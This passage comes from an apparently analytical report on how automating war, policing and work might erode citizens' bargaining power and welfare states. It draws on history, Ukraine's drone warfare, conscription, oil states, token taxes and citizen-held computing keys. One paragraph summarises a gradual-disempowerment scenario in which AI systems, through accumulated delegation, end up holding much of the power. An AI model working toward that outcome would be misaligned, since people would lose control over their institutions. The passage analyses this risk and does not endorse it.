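None of these writers cites Titmuss, Andreski or Scheidel, though some come close to repeating them. Smith's example of a farmer with a gun resembles Andreski's account of cheap weapons. So does Drago and Laine's example of bronze and iron, which they took from a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, until iron made it possible to arm whole populations.

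| Writer | What machines take over | Sources for the history or theory |
|---|---|---|
| Starke | Fighting | Recent research on war and welfare, including Obinger and Schmitt |
| Smith | Fighting and policing, with some discussion of work | None in 2013; Charles Tilly and Paul Kennedy in 2025 |
| James | Fighting and work | None named |
| Hibbard | Fighting and work | Brynjolfsson and McAfee, on work only |
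| Drutman and Mounk | Fighting, policing and work | Acemoglu and Robinson; Barrington Moore |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Fighting, policing, work and law | Charles Tilly; Beblawi and Luciani on rentier states |
| Drago and Laine | Fighting, policing and work | Ian Morris; McInnes and colleagues; research on oil states |
| von Knebel | Fighting, policing and work | Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage; Ticchi and Vindigni |
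| Severini | Fighting, with some discussion of work | Hobbes and Clausewitz |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly for the claim that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. This is close to Titmuss's premise, but it comes from a separate literature on how states formed. As a result, most of these writers do not address how to separate the effect of the state's need for people from the effects of destruction and debt, a problem that has occupied researchers on war and welfare. Von Knebel does compare rival explanations, but for the rise of democracy rather than welfare.

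### Who would gain

Smith fears the rich, who would own the robot armies. Drago and Laine name a wider group of winners, including governments, AI companies and the owners of land, energy and computing power, and they expect people to remain in charge of these at least for a while. Von Knebel worries most about wealthy elites, who might turn against democracy once they needed fewer workers and had more to lose from redistribution. Von Knebel gives less weight to automated armies and cheaper repression, which would strengthen autocrats.

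Severini thinks power will pass from citizens to the firms that make the machines. Ukraine and Russia have both gone to great lengths to keep access to Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Pentagon's Project Maven, a software programme for planning and targeting, began as a $70 million contract and grew to $1.5 billion, more than half of it for the data company Palantir. Severini does not think governments can solve the problem by nationalising such firms, because the firms are valuable for their ability to innovate quickly. He asks how many of the AI company Anthropic's staff would stay if the US government seized it.

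If Severini is right, governments lose bargaining power too. Some refusal also remains, but it moves from soldiers to engineers. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, but the project continued because Palantir took over the work.

How many people keep this kind of leverage depends on which skills the new weapons require. One reply to the forum post contrasts a young engineer flying a cheap drone with an AI executive who controls a model worth billions. If wars depend on people like the engineer, states will have to keep a large class of skilled people on their side, but they may need only a few thousand specialists if wars depend on people like the executive.

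Kulveit and colleagues consider a further possibility, that AI systems, rather than any group of people, end up with much of the power. This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and ministries would hand over one decision after another because the AI decides faster and better, and those that didn't would fall behind their rivals. In that case, even the rich and the rulers would eventually lose control.

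### Whether the loss would be gradual

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes citizens losing their bargaining power gradually, while Drago and Laine, like von Knebel, say the loss could be gradual or sudden. Drago and Laine describe office work as a pyramid that AI hollows out from the bottom. Firms first stop hiring juniors, then lay off more experienced staff, and in some cases eventually replace the chief executive. Smith, by contrast, imagines a threshold, the day when robot armies become more cost-effective than infantry.

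Workers can also lose their bargaining power suddenly even if automation is gradual. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before every task is automated. Workers whose pay rose in the early years might reasonably conclude that they had nothing to fear. Something similar could happen to soldiers, since skilled drone pilots are scarce and valuable until drones can fly themselves.

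The pace of automation may also vary between countries. Severini argues that Ukraine, which is short of people, has good reason to use robots even when they are worse than soldiers. Russia can call on more men and has less access to advanced electronics, so it has less reason to switch.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is far from certain, because mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or a political revolt while governments still depend on enough of their citizens to have to listen to them.

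People would have to secure their position while they still had some bargaining power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* calls for taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to introduce them. In 2016, Drutman and Mounk thought that little time was left for redistribution.

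## The disputed points: soldiers, lasting institutions and the vote

Even if Titmuss was right about 1940, welfare may not depend on war today. After seventy years of paying pensions, a state has many other reasons to continue. Millions of pensioners vote, so even parties that dislike the cost promise to protect pensions. Workers have planned their old age around them, and the state already has the records, staff and taxes to keep paying. The political scientist Paul Pierson made a well-known version of this argument in the 1990s, after Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had found most of the welfare state very hard to cut.

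Pensioners are good evidence for this view. They receive a large part of social spending in rich countries, although few of them work and almost none could fight. If governments looked after only the people they needed, they would probably have cut pensions first. Those who expect automation to weaken welfare can reply that the old earned their claim while the state still needed them, and that workers accept paying for pensions because they expect to receive one. Neither reason would apply to a generation that had never worked.

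The two sides disagree about how much states still need soldiers, whether welfare has outlasted that need, and whether voters could keep a share of what machines produce.

### Why mass armies came and went

Technology has both increased and reduced the need for soldiers in the past. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railways, food was hard to transport, so armies mostly lived off the land they crossed, and an army of millions would have starved. Napoleon's armies had to move quickly partly because they would otherwise have run out of food. Trains could feed an army of millions and the telegraph let generals command it, which made it possible to put a tenth of a country's people in uniform. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

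The data broadly fit this account. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to use railways extensively in a war, and shrank after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Armies showed no clear jump in size after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with the mass army.

The evidence is stronger for railways than for missiles. Governments that expected a war seldom laid extra track, so a long railway network probably didn't just reflect a government's existing desire for a big army. Onorato and colleagues admit that they cannot say the same of missiles. A state that had already decided on a smaller force may have bought missiles to go with it.

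Their paper cites Titmuss on the origins of the welfare state, and Von Knebel draws on that paper. So at least one writer on automation is indirectly linked to Titmuss.

### How fast equipment replaces soldiers

Adams (2024), in *The rise and fall of armies*, models the decline. Two countries at war each divide their people into soldiers and workers, and the workers produce food, military equipment and everything else. As workers become more productive, each soldier costs the country more in lost output, and equipment becomes cheaper by comparison.

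How far the army then shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how readily equipment replaces soldiers when their relative prices change. If G is equipment, N is soldiers, Z is productivity and ε is the elasticity, the model gives:

G/N grows in proportion to Z^ε

Each soldier costs Z in lost output, so the ratio of equipment spending to the cost of soldiers is proportional to Z^(ε−1). If ε is 1, the ratio is constant. If ε is above 1, the share of the population in the army eventually falls towards zero, while military spending settles at a stable share of income.

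Adams estimates an elasticity of 1.15 to 1.24 from data on wars between 1816 and 2007. The figures below are this report's own calculations from his equation. The last two columns assume that equipment spending stays a constant share of national income.

| Elasticity | Equipment per soldier when productivity doubles | Equipment spending relative to soldiers' cost | Productivity growth needed to halve the army's share of the population | Time this takes at 2 per cent growth a year |
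|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as much | Up 15 per cent | 32-fold | About 175 years |
| 3 | 8 times as much | 4 times as high | 1.4-fold | About 18 years |

At the historical elasticity, growth alone would take many generations to end the need for soldiers. The argument from automation therefore holds only if the elasticity rises, which could happen if machines learn to make the decisions soldiers now make. Adams's data end before cheap drones arrived, so they cannot show whether this has begun. They also leave out reserves and civilian contractors, so some of the decline may just be work that armies have outsourced.

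Real armies have shrunk much faster than the first row of the table implies. *Ghost in the Machine*, a historical essay on unmanned war, notes that the active US military in 2024, about 1.28 million people, was roughly the size of the US Army alone in 1955. The country's population has doubled since then. The end of the draft and of the Cold War probably explain much of the difference, and governments can reverse such decisions.

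### Ukraine and the return of conscription

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry. A brigade spokesman, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, said it had used dozens of machines, including ground vehicles with machine guns and exploding drones. According to Severini, the machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. The account comes largely from the brigade, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) described the attack only as reported.

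The attack spared Ukraine's scarce infantry, but soldiers still piloted the machines remotely. Drones also need mechanics, programmers and factory workers. *GI Jobs* (Ilzetzki and Reichardt, 2026) reports that American military jobs already demand more skill than the average civilian job. Automation may therefore reduce a state's need for infantry while it still competes hard for technicians.

Automation may later reduce the need for pilots too. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, mentions a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 drones. Both sides in Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones, though Severini notes that most systems still need a constant link to an operator, which the enemy can jam.

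The war in Ukraine has so far required large numbers of both soldiers and machines. Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025 and still conscripts soldiers. Russia invaded with about 150,000 troops and, on Vision of Humanity's figures, has since had about 1.4 million dead and wounded. This supports *Ghost in the Machine*'s main claim that when equally advanced countries fight for survival, each escalates until it needs very large numbers of people. The essay compares today's hopes for drones with Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when some people wanted to merge the army into the air force. By 1961 Kennedy had concluded that the United States needed more flexible forces, because nuclear weapons were no use in small wars.

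Someone who expects automation to go further can answer that a robot, unlike a nuclear bomb, might hold a trench or search a house. Ukraine could provide better evidence than either analogy. If it held the same front with fewer people in total, counting those in workshops as well as trenches, its need for people would have fallen.

Other European governments are looking for more soldiers. Lithuania, Sweden, Latvia and Croatia have all brought back conscription since 2015. Germany suspended it in 2011 and now wants to expand its forces from about 187,000 to at least 260,000 by 2035 (Williams, *Germany cannot find enough soldiers*, 2026). The government contacted nearly 300,000 eighteen-year-olds about a new voluntary service, but by 18 June 2026 only 530 had final confirmation of a place. The forces have still grown to their largest size in about 13 years (Militarnyi, *The Bundeswehr Grows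 Despite Record Numbers of Service Refusals*, 2026). Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that German service was still voluntary in October 2026, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the country would need to return to conscription.

A German draft would be a useful test of Titmuss's thesis. If he was right, it should strengthen demands for better public services and for higher taxes on people too old or too rich to serve. A draft that took only a small share of each year's eighteen-year-olds would be a weak test, though, because most families would give up nothing.

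### Civilians as targets

Machines might also take over the fighting without making civilians safer. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, starts from the idea that countries fight to make each other give in. If one robot army destroys another, the losing government can refuse to surrender and build more robots. The winner then has to destroy something the loser values more, and people are the obvious target. A country without robots has an even stronger reason to attack civilians, since it gains little by destroying machines that its enemy can replace.

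Yet the same civilians would contribute less to the war. Gartzke expects military power to lie increasingly in factories "rather than in the homestead, the farm, nurseries and schools". If he is right, a government could lose the military reason Titmuss described for keeping children healthy, even though its cities could still be bombed as they were in the Blitz.

The government might still need these people to hold out under attack. An enemy that bombs civilians is trying to break their will, so their morale has military value, as it did in 1940. But it matters only if losing it would force the government to give in. A dictator with a robot army and robot police could ignore civilian morale, whereas an elected government would find that much harder.

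### Spending, taxes and inequality after conscription

Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country's welfare state shrank as a result. OECD figures show that public social spending rose between 1980 and 2019 from about 13 to 18 per cent of GDP in the United States, and from about 16 to 20 per cent in Britain. The wartime boost that Obinger and Schmitt measured had faded by then, and the displacement effect can hardly explain growth that continued for decades after the war. Much of the growth came from ageing populations and rising medical costs, so it does not prove that governments had become more generous.

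The top rate of US income tax fell from 70 per cent when the draft ended to 28 per cent by 1988, and is now 37 per cent. In Britain the top rate on earnings fell from 83 per cent in the late 1970s to 40 per cent in 1988, and is now 45 per cent. Income inequality rose sharply in both countries during the 1980s.

This fits the equal sacrifice argument, though less well in Britain, where a Labour government raised the top rate to 83 per cent in 1974, eleven years after the last conscripts had left. Trade unions were also losing members in the 1980s, and governments in both countries had come to believe lower taxes would make their economies grow.

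Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026), in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market*, compare American states and firms that gained or lost military orders. They find that these orders created factory jobs and reduced inequality. The decline in defence production between the 1950s and the 1990s explains about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment and nearly a tenth of the rise in the top tenth's share of income. War production therefore helped ordinary Americans through jobs as well as benefits.

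The record is strong evidence against the idea that welfare collapses when conscription ends. But the countries that ended conscription still needed workers, so we can't infer from it what would happen if machines took over the work too. Better evidence would come from a democracy where wages had fallen to a small share of national income for some years, but no such country exists yet.

### Britain's budget dispute of 2025

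Britain has begun to rearm without conscription. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to raise defence spending to 2.5 per cent of GDP by 2027 and to pay for it by cutting foreign aid. A month later ministers announced cuts to disability and sickness benefits, which they expected to save about £5 billion a year by the end of the decade. Many people saw a choice between defence and welfare, although the two decisions were separate and ministers defended the benefit cuts mainly by pointing to the rising number of claims and their own limits on borrowing.

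In 1940 the War Cabinet responded to danger by subsidising milk. In 2025 the government wanted more weapons but not many more people, and it did not widen social provision. The need explanation predicts this difference, but Britain was not at war in 2025, so the comparison makes the explanation look better supported than it is.

More than 120 Labour MPs then threatened to block the benefit cuts. On 1 July the government dropped its plan to tighten the rules for the main disability benefit, and lost most of the savings. Many recipients cannot work, and the army would not take them. They kept the benefit because enough MPs cared about them or feared for their own seats. This is strong evidence that elected institutions can protect people whom the state does not need, at least against cuts of this size. A much larger military budget that lasted for many years would be a harder test.

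### What voters get when the money comes from oil

Oil states are the closest existing comparison to a state that lives on the profits of machines. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same claim of abject poverty about Oman, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. The claim is reasonable for Venezuela in its recent crisis but wrong for Saudi Arabia.

Gulf governments have shared a good deal of their oil money with citizens, largely by employing them. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that in 2001 more than 60 per cent of working nationals in most Gulf states were on the public payroll, and 90 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. These jobs were secure and well paid, with lighter workloads than in private firms, and young people often stayed unemployed while waiting for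 one.

The Gulf states fit poorly with a simple version of the need explanation. In several of them, foreign workers do most of the work but receive few state benefits, while the governments provide generously for citizens whose work they need much less. Bargaining power explains this better. An employer can send a foreign worker home and hire another, so the worker has little power to hold out for more, whereas a ruler cannot easily replace his citizens and may fear a revolt.

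But the citizens' position was not secure. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities and people protested. Chan and colleagues report that the authorities often responded with more repression. Elsewhere, rulers with oil have shared much less. Equatorial Guinea has had the same president since 1979, and much of its population has stayed poor despite its oil.

Citizens of these countries cannot vote their rulers out, so these cases are not evidence of what voters would do. Norway is more relevant because it was already a democracy with a large welfare state when it found oil, and its voters have kept both. It still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the amount is not fixed. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half.

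Established democracies with large oil revenues have not gone on to abandon elections or public services. The case for pessimism would be much stronger if they had. There are very few such countries, and in all of them people still work and pay taxes, but their experience suggests that it matters a great deal whether citizens can vote before the money arrives.

### Whether governments could afford the services

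Voters can keep public services only if the government can pay for them, and automation may make that harder in countries that tax wages more heavily than profits. For example, if a country taxed wages at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and automation moved €5 of every €100 of income from wages to profits, the government would collect €1 less from each €100.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* estimates the effect for the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. If public services grow as fast as people want, the government deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of GDP, but if governments only keep services at their present level, it falls by 1.5 per cent. Services could grow by about 7 per cent without adding to the deficit, but people would want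 them to grow by about 11 per cent.

So automation on this scale would not force governments to close hospitals. Voters could have better services than today, and all the services they wanted if they accepted somewhat higher taxes. But if foreigners own the new machines, the country cannot tax much of the profit, and the deficit can rise even if services do not grow. Countries without large AI companies of their own have the most reason to worry about this.

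The model doesn't predict what governments will choose. It also assumes everyone still has a job, and in its main version wages rise. Its voters are therefore still workers who have lost very little of their bargaining power.

### Token taxes and shares of computing power

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax the use of AI directly. AI models process text in small units called tokens, and companies already bill customers by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would receive some of the money.

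A token tax would be hard to enforce. AI companies could under-report their tokens, and outsiders do not yet have a reliable way to check the count without access to the model. Firms that ran open models on their own computers would not be buying tokens. Small countries might also face American retaliation, as some did when they taxed digital services.

A larger problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to sales between businesses. Irwin and colleagues chose this to avoid discouraging investment. But a firm that replaced its accountants with an AI system would be a business customer, so it would pay no token tax on the work its accountants used to do. The government would lose the accountants' income tax and have to make it up from consumers.

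Even a token tax that raised plenty of money would not replace the power to strike. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed giving citizens computing power they could withhold. Each person would hold a digital key to a small part of the country's supply, and nobody could use that part unless the keyholder switched it on or rented it out. If citizens' keys controlled 30 per cent of a country's computing power, for example, half the keyholders could shut down 15 per cent of it by refusing to rent. For a government that relied on AI profits, that might do as much harm as a large strike does today.

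This comes closer to replacing the strike than any cash payment could, but it has weaknesses that labour does not. A worker's skill is in his own head, while the chips would sit in a data centre that someone else owned and the police could enter. The government could also build new data centres without keys, which would shrink the share of computing power that citizens controlled. Poor people might sign their keys over to a company for years in return for cash, and then have nothing to withhold when they needed to. Engineers could test in advance whether a data centre's owner could run the chips without the keys, but not whether a future government would respect the law that created the keys, so they would still depend on courts and elections.
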